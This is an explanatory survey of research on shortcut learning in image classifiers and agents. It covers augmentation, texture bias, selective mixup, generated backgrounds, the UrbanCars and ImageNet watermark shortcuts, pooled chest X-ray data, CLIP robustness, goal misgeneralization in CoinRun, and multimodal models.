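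The network's activation function grows like $|z|^r$ for small inputs, with $r \ge 3$. Let $g$ be the network's alignment with core feature $k$, and $h$ its alignment with the noise in one particular example. Early in training, ignoring constants,

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \rho_k\, g^{\,r-1}, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, h^{\,r-1}.$$

Every example that contains the core feature contributes to $g$, while only one example contributes to $h$. But strong noise makes that one contribution large, and it also gives $h$ a head start: if the initial weights have size $\sigma_0$, then $g$ starts near $\sigma_0$ and $h$ near $\sigma_0\sigma$. Solving the two equations gives the time each route takes:

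$$t_{\text{learn}} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma_0^{\,r-2}\rho_k}, \qquad t_{\text{memorise}} \approx \frac{n}{\sigma_0^{\,r-2}\sigma^{r}}.$$

The network learns a feature before it memorises the training examples only if more than about $\sigma^r$ of them contain it ($n\rho_k > \sigma^r$). With $r = 3$ and $\sigma = 4$, the threshold is 64 examples. If 960 of 1,000 photographs show an animal facing right and 40 show one facing left, the network learns the right-facing view and memorises the other 40 photographs. Adding a mirror image of every photograph gives 1,000 examples of each view, so the network learns both.

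Shen and colleagues prove a version of this for one common feature and several rare ones. Without augmentation, the network fits the whole training set but misclassifies about half of new examples with rare features, no better than guessing. With augmentation, its error on new examples tends to zero as the dimension grows. Both results apply to the point when the network first fits every training example with a clear margin. It could still learn the rare features later, though the gradients are small by then. The augmentation in the theorem is also better targeted than those used in practice, since it turns each core feature exactly into each of the others.

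The theorem covers noise unique to each example. For a spurious feature that many examples share, there is only a proof sketch, in which the feature's early growth depends on how much more often it appears in one class than the other. An experiment with cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10 provides better evidence. The researchers added a fixed row of random pixels to some of the training images, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. They compared training on these images with training in which the row moved up or down by up to two pixels in each epoch. The test images did not have the added row.

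Moving the row improved test accuracy even when the two ranges of positions did not overlap. A row in the upper half still always meant "cat", so the augmentation had not weakened the correlation, and no other pixel had changed. The gain must have come from making the row harder to learn. Random cropping, which also shifts the animals, sometimes helped more.

### Texture and shape

The best-known attempt to change a network's features through augmentation concerns texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, a method that repaints one image in the style of another, to make pictures such as the cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the percentage that matched the shape became known as shape bias. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

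To make texture uninformative, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. To check that this worked, they tested a network that sees only 9-by-9-pixel patches. Its top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class was among its five best guesses) was 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but 10.0% on the repainted version. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81% and coped better with almost every kind of image distortion tested. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones raised this accuracy to 76.7%.

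*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) showed that ordinary augmentations can also strengthen or weaken this bias. Standard ImageNet training uses random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the picture and often cut off the object's outline. Replacing them with central crops raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Colour distortion, blur and noise also raised it, but rotating the images did not. The table shows the results as the researchers added one change after another.

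| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + stronger augmentation | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

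Colour distortion alone accounts for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches. The last three changes raised shape bias by another 26 points, but they hardly affected accuracy on sketches and lowered accuracy on ImageNet by almost five points. Even in these results, a higher shape bias did not reliably bring better accuracy under distribution shift.

*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) tested the link directly. The researchers trained networks on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, together with different kinds of altered image, and measured accuracy on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and frost. The second column shows how many of 100 images with conflicting cues the network classified by shape.

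| Images added in training | Classified by shape, of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge drawings | 55 | 71.8% |
| Repainted edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Training on edge drawings, which contain no texture, made the network rely on shape more than training on repainted photographs did. But it did slightly worse on corrupted images than the network trained on photographs alone. The most robust network had a fairly low shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles causes the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Repainting photographs in the style of other photographs worked nearly as well as repainting them in the style of paintings.

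The paper also found that the ordinary network already had many robust features but gave them little weight. Using blurred images to adjust only the parameters of its normalisation layers, which rescale features inside the network, raised accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. This agrees with the results of last-layer retraining, though the adjustment required examples of the corruption itself.

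In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether these networks were biased towards texture at all. They point out that the images with conflicting cues have the misleading texture all over the background as well as on the object, and that the "texture" often includes pieces of outline. Instead of using such images, they removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The same architecture trained with a modern recipe, which includes stronger augmentation, kept 62% on this last test.

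The comparison between cues is slightly uneven. By the paper's measures, a smoothing filter with nearly the same settings left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that these networks mainly use texture, and it suggests that repainting may also have worked by disrupting small local shapes.

### Does the variety of augmentations matter?

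If the variety of styles is what makes a network robust, more varied augmentation should help more. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, tried to measure this. Let $m$ be a model trained on unaltered images, $A(m, D)$ its accuracy on a dataset $D$, and $D'_{\text{val}}$ an augmented copy of the validation set $D_{\text{val}}$. Then

$$\text{affinity} = A(m, D'_{\text{val}}) - A(m, D_{\text{val}}), \qquad \text{diversity} = \text{final training loss with the augmentation}.$$

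An affinity near zero means the model handles altered images much like unaltered ones. High diversity means the altered training set is hard to fit.

Across 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, neither affinity nor diversity predicted test accuracy by itself. Accuracy was better with higher affinity at a given diversity, and generally better with higher diversity at a given affinity. Some useful augmentations had low affinity. For example, rotating half of the images by 45 degrees lowered the accuracy of a model trained without it by more than 15 points, but training with it improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than 2 points. *DivAug* (2021), which measures diversity by variance instead of training loss, also reports larger gains with more diversity, and finds that diversity and affinity conflict somewhat.

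Part of the benefit of data augmentation comes from having more distinct images. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues altered each image once and kept that version throughout training, almost every augmentation did worse than no augmentation. But in an experiment by Shen and colleagues with a fixed total of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, one altered copy was nearly as useful as a new photograph, provided at least half of the images were originals.

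All these accuracies are in-distribution, and affinity can be misleading when a model relies on a shortcut. For the imaginary Waterbirds classifier that uses only the background, randomising every background would cut accuracy from 95% to 50%, an affinity of −45 points, while mirroring the images would leave affinity at zero. A developer who chose augmentations for high affinity would therefore keep mirroring, which preserves the shortcut, and reject background randomisation, which breaks it. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues warn that augmentation may amplify biases in the data or the model.

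AugMix, a widely used method from 2020, aims to make networks robust to image corruption by training them on varied images that stay similar to the originals. It passes a photograph through several random chains of alterations, blends the results with the original, and penalises the network if its predictions for the different versions disagree. Mummadi and colleagues note that it is unclear whether such methods lead networks to learn different features or only better versions of the same ones.

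### Mixing examples from different groups

Another way to create variety is to blend two training examples. Mixup, the standard method, draws a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and trains on

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Blending random pairs of images and their labels does little to reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. Blending a typical waterbird photo with a typical landbird photo might give a background that is 70% water and a label that is 70% "waterbird", so the background still predicts the label.

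Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, therefore choose the pairs deliberately. Their method, LISA, blends either two images with the same label but different backgrounds, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land, or two images with the same background but different labels, such as a waterbird on water and a landbird on water. For a simple Gaussian model with a strong spurious correlation and enough data, they prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM or ordinary mixup. The table gives worst-group accuracies in their experiments, where "upweighting" means giving small groups more weight in the loss.

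| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Mixup | 3.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Upweighting | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Mixup and upweighting | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

Choosing the pairs also changes how often each group appears in training. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad, 2023) argues that this explains much of the benefit. For example, the Waterbirds training set has 1,057 images of waterbirds on water and 184 of landbirds on water. If each image is paired with one of the other class on the same background, the partners are 1,057 landbirds and 184 waterbirds, which brings the total to 1,241 of each. The classes are balanced on land in the same way, so the background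 no longer predicts the type of bird.

To separate the two effects, Teney and colleagues trained on the same selected pairs without blending them. On Waterbirds, this worked as well as the best selective mixup, as did simply resampling the groups. On CivilComments, the best selection rule did better without blending. On yearbook portraits, however, blending pairs of the same class helped even though it did not change the class proportions, and combining it with resampling gave the best result. When they swapped that dataset's training and test periods, so that the test data were less balanced than the training data, the methods that had helped became harmful.

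So on Waterbirds, LISA is mostly an indirect way to balance the groups. Balancing may not explain all of its gains on Colored MNIST and CelebA, which Teney and colleagues did not test. LISA beat upweighting by 7.3 points on Colored MNIST and 6.0 on CelebA, but it beat upweighting combined with ordinary mixup by only 1.5 and 1.3. Choosing which images to pair therefore seems to add little once the groups are balanced and the images are blended.

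### Generated backgrounds

Blending can only reuse what is in the training set. Image generators can put an object in a place where nobody photographed it. (Some researchers also use synthetic images to make several models disagree, which is a different purpose.)

Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, combine generated backgrounds with a training objective that tells the network to ignore them:

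1. A detection model and a segmentation model find the object and cut it out.
2. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, paints new backgrounds from text prompts. For Waterbirds, each bird gets an ocean, a lake, a mountain and a forest.
3. The network learns to give two pictures of the same object on different backgrounds similar internal features, and pictures of different objects dissimilar ones. This step doesn't use the class labels.
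4. The network then trains on the labels, first with equal weight for each group and then with group DRO.

If the original photograph stays in the training set, four of every five Waterbirds images have a background that is independent of the bird. By the formula above, with $q = 0.8$, the background's predictivity falls from 95% to 59%.

The next table gives worst-group accuracies from the paper's comparison. Decompose-and-Compose recombines parts of existing training images, and Diffusion Driven Balancing uses a diffusion model to repaint the object.

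| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | 92.4% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | 88.4% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| Generative randomisation | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

On Waterbirds and NICO++, the new method performs nearly the same as last-layer retraining, which needs no generated images. On MetaShift, it does better by about nine points. MetaShift's training images show cats only with sofas and beds and dogs only with benches and bicycles, while its test images show both animals on shelves. Generated images would be expected to help most here because there are no minority examples to reweight. In the NICO++ training data, by contrast, foxes and wolves both appear in all four settings.

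Without the third step, training with the generated images gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.6% on Waterbirds, below the 91.6% for group DRO on the original photographs. Using the same learning rate for all layers reduced accuracy more than leaving out the third step did, to 85.8%. The new backgrounds therefore can't account for all of the improvement over ERM.

### How augmentation fails

An augmentation can leave the shortcut intact. Mirroring a photograph of a waterbird keeps the water in the image, and ordinary mixup lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 7.5 points. Even an augmentation that works as intended addresses only the shortcuts its designer considered, and removing one shortcut can increase the model's reliance on another.

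Data augmentation can also damage the core feature. Random crops remove outlines, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that turning every CIFAR-10 image upside down cut test accuracy by almost 50%. The damage was reversible, since using the flipped images for only the first third of training raised accuracy slightly above the baseline. Whether an augmentation does damage depends on the field. Burgert and colleagues found that, compared with models for everyday photographs, models for medical images rely more on colour and models for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture. If those cues are core features in their fields, then colour distortion or repainting, which helped on ImageNet, would remove information that a model needs.

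Finally, the alteration can leave traces that a network learns to use. The closest evidence comes from the repainted ImageNet. Networks trained on it did worse than ordinary networks on only one distortion, blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings add too much fine detail and that the networks may come to depend on it.

Generated images carry a similar risk. If a developer generates only waterbirds on land, because those are rare, any flaw the generator leaves around the bird's edge predicts "waterbird" perfectly and may be easier to learn than the bird itself. Generating the same number of variants of every photograph, on the same backgrounds, gives both classes the same share of generated images, so a flaw common to all of them no longer predicts the label. Yadav and colleagues do this for Waterbirds. They also paste the original bird back over the generated picture with a softened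 edge and discard images in which a detector no longer finds the object. Their ablations do not test whether the network uses any remaining traces. One could check this by repainting a test photograph with a background of the same kind as its own and seeing whether the prediction changes.

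## Does more varied training data remove shortcuts or replace them with others?

New data can supply the variety that augmentation creates artificially, and sometimes a little is enough. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a network, called an agent, which tries out actions and learns to repeat those that lead to a reward. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way.

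The researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable to find out which cue the agent used. The agent passed through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different shortcut from the part that chooses actions, even though both had the same training.

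The training levels already varied a great deal, because a program generated each layout. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, used 100,000 levels. Its agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, but still ran past the coin instead of seeking it out. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so varying the layouts did not weaken the shortcut.

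Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. When they did this in just 2% of levels, the agent missed moved coins much less often, and changing more levels reduced the misses further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

### How many exceptions are enough?

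The 2% figure does not hold in other games. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region of a maze where the reward, a piece of cheese, could appear, starting from the upper right corner. The agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions can fail. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which following the shortcut gives a worse result than pursuing the real goal, and let the total reward in any level lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always follows the shortcut loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each of these. Its average reward $V$ is therefore close to the best possible average $V^*$:

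$$V_{\text{shortcut}} \ge V^* - \alpha.$$

If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can produce the shortcut agent. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is. Similarly, average accuracy on Waterbirds hides failures on the rarest group because that group has little weight in the average.

In their experiments, agents given ordinary training learned not to rely on the shortcut only when it failed in about 10% of training levels in two games, and about 1% in a third. An alternative is to train more often on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that follows the shortcut has high regret on exactly the levels where the shortcut fails, so this method shows it more of them. In a maze game where the cheese was usually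 in one corner, ordinary training needed the cheese to be elsewhere in 10% of levels, but all the regret-based methods worked with 1%.

These methods depend on a good estimate of the best possible reward. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were biased. The methods also can't repeat exceptions that never occur, although a version that edited levels could create them.

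### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Photographs usually contain several cues, and varying one may leave the others intact. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to test this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background beside another object. Alleys and fire hydrants, for example, are urban cues, while forest roads and cows are country cues.

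In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only the background in 4.75%, only the object in 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%. The test set contains all combinations equally often.

The table shows accuracy on the training mix, then how much that accuracy changes when one or both cues are uncommon for that type of car. CutMix is an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another. EIIL infers groups from the predictions of a network trained by ERM for one or two epochs. Subsampling discards images until the labelled groups are the same size.

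| Method | Training mix | Uncommon background | Uncommon object | Both uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| EIIL, one epoch | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, two epochs | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| Subsampling by background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling by object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
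| Subsampling by both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Subsampling by background removes the link between the background and the car, but it more than triples the drop in accuracy when the object is uncommon. This happens because the method keeps about 10% of the images, and the object still matches the car in 95% of those. The model also can no longer use the background to fit most examples early in training, so the background no longer reduces the gradient for the object. Subsampling by both cues avoids this problem but keeps only about 1% of the images, which is probably why accuracy on the training mix falls to 71.1%.

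The two versions of EIIL fail in opposite directions because the network learns the background cue earlier than the object cue. After one epoch of ERM, its predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation images and with the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Groups inferred after the first epoch therefore mostly reflect the background, and those inferred after the second reflect the object better.

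Increased reliance on one cue usually did not cancel the benefit of reduced reliance on the other. Every method in the table except CutMix did better than ERM when both cues were uncommon, even if it had increased reliance on one of them. Whether such a method is better overall depends on which combinations of cues occur where people use the model.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) found a small effect of the same kind inside trained classifiers, where weakening the influence of one UrbanCars cue could raise the relative contribution of the other. The changes in the table are much larger, probably because the networks learn different features when the training data or its weighting changes.

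UrbanCars is still difficult for methods that have to infer the shortcuts. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 20.0%. SPARE, which reached 91.6% on Waterbirds by clustering early predictions, scored 22.9% or 32.3%, depending on the optimiser. The paper's own method, Peel, reached 94.1% when the researchers gave it a list of the cues. Another method, ShortcutProbe, reached 88.5% without a list by using class labels on validation data.

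### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found an unintended shortcut in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, typically the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton images in the validation set has one, so ordinary testing could not reveal the shortcut.

The ImageNet-W test set consists of the ImageNet validation images with a transparent watermark that repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut". With the watermark added, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

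The next table compares augmentations that each target one cue. The researchers trained only new final layers on top of a frozen ResNet-50 feature extractor. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy. The last column compares images on backgrounds from the same class with those on backgrounds from random classes.

| Augmentation | Watermark added, all classes | Watermark added, cartons | Repainted images | Random backgrounds |
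|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Watermarks | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Repainting | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| New backgrounds | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that repainting and background changes strengthen the watermark shortcut, partly because they leave the watermark in place or make it more visible. The evidence is weaker than on UrbanCars because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the increase from 30 to 36 points on cartons comes from three images. The other increases are also small. The table does show clearly that an augmentation for one cue does little to reduce reliance on the others.

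### Last Layer Ensemble

Combining all the augmentations in one training set is the obvious remedy, but a single classifier may not fit them all well. Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' method, therefore uses a separate final layer for each one:

1. Choose an augmentation that alters each known shortcut. On ImageNet these are added watermarks, repainting and new backgrounds.
2. Train one final layer on the original images and one on each kind of altered image, all on top of the same feature extractor.
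3. Train another layer to recognise which alteration an image has undergone. Its gradient doesn't reach the feature extractor, so it can't push the extractor to learn the shortcuts.
4. For a new image, combine the final layers' outputs, giving more weight to those whose alteration the image seems to have.

A repainted image, for example, should get its prediction mostly from the layer trained on repainted images. With this weighting, adding a watermark reduced accuracy by 6.2 points, compared with 17.8 when the final layers were simply averaged. A single final layer trained on all the augmentations did nearly as well on watermarks, with a drop of 6.7 points, but its accuracy fell by 66.8 points on repainted images, compared with about 61 with the weighting.

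The method doesn't need labels for which images contain which shortcut, so it can be used on large datasets. But the user must know the number and kinds of shortcuts and have an augmentation for each. The method could not have included an augmentation for the watermark before anyone noticed it.

### Pooling data can create a correlation

Collecting data from more sources doesn't require identifying shortcuts in advance, but a model can learn to use the source itself as a shortcut. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one of four collections, then added a second collection. They tested on both, so the added data made the training set more like the test set. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease in each collection. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding the second collection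 reduced the lowest of these four accuracies.

Disease rates differ between the collections, as they did in the data that Zech and colleagues pooled, so an image's source becomes a clue to the diagnosis. Pneumothorax appears in 9.25% of CheXpert's roughly 192,000 images but only 0.31% of PadChest's roughly 100,000. If these two were pooled, about 98% of the pneumothorax cases would come from CheXpert, compared with about 64% of the images without pneumothorax.

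A network shown only the central 8-by-8 pixels of an image also identified which of the four collections the image came from with 73% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Networks trained only to detect disease learned features that separated the collections almost perfectly, including collections they had never trained on.

To check whether the networks used this information, Compton and colleagues looked at how the errors changed. A network that relies on the source should improve on patients for whom the source suggests the right answer and get worse on the others. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases where pooling did harm.

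Pooling also has a benefit, partly because it provides more examples. When the researchers kept the size of the training set constant, adding a second source did harm in 51% of comparisons, up from 43%. The result also depended on the disease. More data almost always helped with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder to detect.

Removing healthy patients until the disease is equally common in both collections breaks the correlation between collection and disease. In the 47 cases where plain pooling had done harm, balancing improved on it 45 times, but only 33 of those networks beat one trained on a single collection. Where plain pooling had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discards data. When the training set was kept the same size, adding a balanced second source did harm in only 16% of comparisons.

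These results don't contradict the finding by Zech and colleagues that pooling improved the overall score, because they concern the worst group.

### Does web-scale data solve the problem?

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from 400 million captioned images from the web. It trains an image network and a text network so that each image matches its own caption. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the best match, without further training. CLIP's accuracy was about 6 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, while most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 points.

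Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. A model that is more accurate on ImageNet is usually also more accurate on shifted data, so they measured effective robustness, which corrects for this:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)).$$

The function $\beta$ gives the accuracy on shifted data that one would expect from an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

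To test whether captions affect robustness, the researchers recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the images with their captions and another on the same images with class labels. The two had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP.

A second experiment compared two models trained on about 15 million images from Flickr. The first trained on the images and their captions, as CLIP does. The second learned from the images alone, then trained on labels produced by searching the captions for class names. The first model's accuracy was 37.9% on ImageNet and 19.9% on average on shifted data, and the second's was 35.7% and 18.8%. Both had higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet.

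Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, because earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore attribute CLIP's robustness to its more diverse training images. Their experiments show that the source of the images matters, but don't vary diversity separately from other differences between ImageNet and Flickr.

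CLIP may also have been trained on images like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images most similar to those in standard test sets. The largest relative losses in accuracy were 11% on sketches and 6% on art and other renditions, so similarity accounts for only part of CLIP's performance.

### CLIP's own shortcuts

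A broad dataset can still contain shortcuts, and tests designed around ImageNet may miss them. Li and colleagues found watermarks on many carton images in LAION, a public web dataset used to train versions of CLIP. Adding a watermark to carton images raised those models' accuracy on them by 12 to 16 percentage points.

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected animal photographs from the nature website iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They kept the animals for which a CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

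Other CLIP models had the same weakness. The table shows how much accuracy dropped from the easier background to the harder one. DataComp and DFN are web datasets whose images were selected more strictly. The numbers in the dataset names are approximate sizes.

| Training data | Smaller model (ViT-B/16) | Larger model (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.0 |
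| DataComp-1B | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| DFN-2B | 14.4 | 10.2 |

Training on five times as much LAION data reduced the drop by less than two points. Switching to DataComp, which is smaller than LAION-2B, reduced it by about four points in the smaller model and more than six in the larger one. Larger models also did better when trained on the same data.

Ordinary ImageNet models had smaller drops in accuracy than CLIP on CounterAnimal, but CounterAnimal uses photographs chosen to expose CLIP's errors, so the result doesn't show that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than other models do. In *FOCUS* (2021), a test of familiar objects in common and uncommon settings, CLIP had the smallest drop of any model tested, at 21.6 points, and a ResNet had the largest, at 29.8.

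The easy and hard photographs also differ in more than their backgrounds. When *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animal from its background, the drop hardly changed for some models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species. The drops in the table are therefore better read as upper limits on the background's effect.

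### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, train on even broader data. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models still use the surroundings to recognise objects. For each object, GPT-4 suggested up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. A detection program then ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each of these things. The researchers asked the model whether the object was present and compared its answers for photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking.

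The table shows how often each model answered "yes" on photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. Each number is an average over objects, using the cue with the largest effect for each object.

| Model | Object present, cue present | Object present, no cue | Object absent, cue present | Object absent, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
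| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026, was less affected on COCO than the older models, but it still missed far more objects when the cue was absent. On a set of ImageNet classes, its gap was 13.8 points, compared with 6.7 for Qwen2-VL. These gaps are for each model's worst cues rather than typical ones. Objects in unusual places may also be harder to see, which could explain some of the misses.

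That can't explain why the models reported absent objects more often when the cue was present. The researchers also removed the parts of the image that contained the object before the model processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO images with the strongest cue and 15.1% of those without it.

Asking the models to ignore misleading backgrounds, or even naming the strongest cue in the question, did not reliably close the gap. A simple classifier trained on the output of a vision encoder, the part that turns the image into numbers, had a similar gap of about 6 points on another dataset. So at least part of the problem arises before the language model processes the image.

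### When does variety break a correlation?

The coin experiments and the hospital data differ in how the new examples change the correlations in the training data. Placing the coin at random breaks the correlation between the reward and the end of the level. X-rays from a second hospital vary in many ways, but if that hospital has few sick patients, adding them creates a correlation between the hospital and the diagnosis. Adding more data of the same kind, like the extra LAION images, mostly preserves the existing correlations.

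The same distinction may explain an odd result in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), which trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of image styles. Training on more styles generally helped the models recognise objects in a new style. But when training included only some of the object classes in the test style, the models did worse on the remaining classes in that style than models that had never seen it. A plausible reason is that the style had become a cue for the classes shown in it, as a hospital can become a cue for a disease.

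Training on varied examples that contradict some shortcuts can also reduce reliance on others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 types of spurious correlation from questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. The best of 15 models answered only 37.1% of the questions correctly, partly because the questions were selected to be difficult. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of many such correlations raised accuracy to 78.4% on types left out of the training. The models seem to have learned to pay more attention to the whole image, not just to avoid particular cues.

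## Do separately trained networks learn different features?

Training several models helps against a shortcut only if they use different features. The easiest way to get several models is to train the same network on the same data with different seeds, which set the random starting weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, prove that networks trained this way can learn different features, so averaging their predictions removes most of their errors. But Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2022), write that changing the seed, the architecture or settings such as the learning rate has no effect on simplicity bias.

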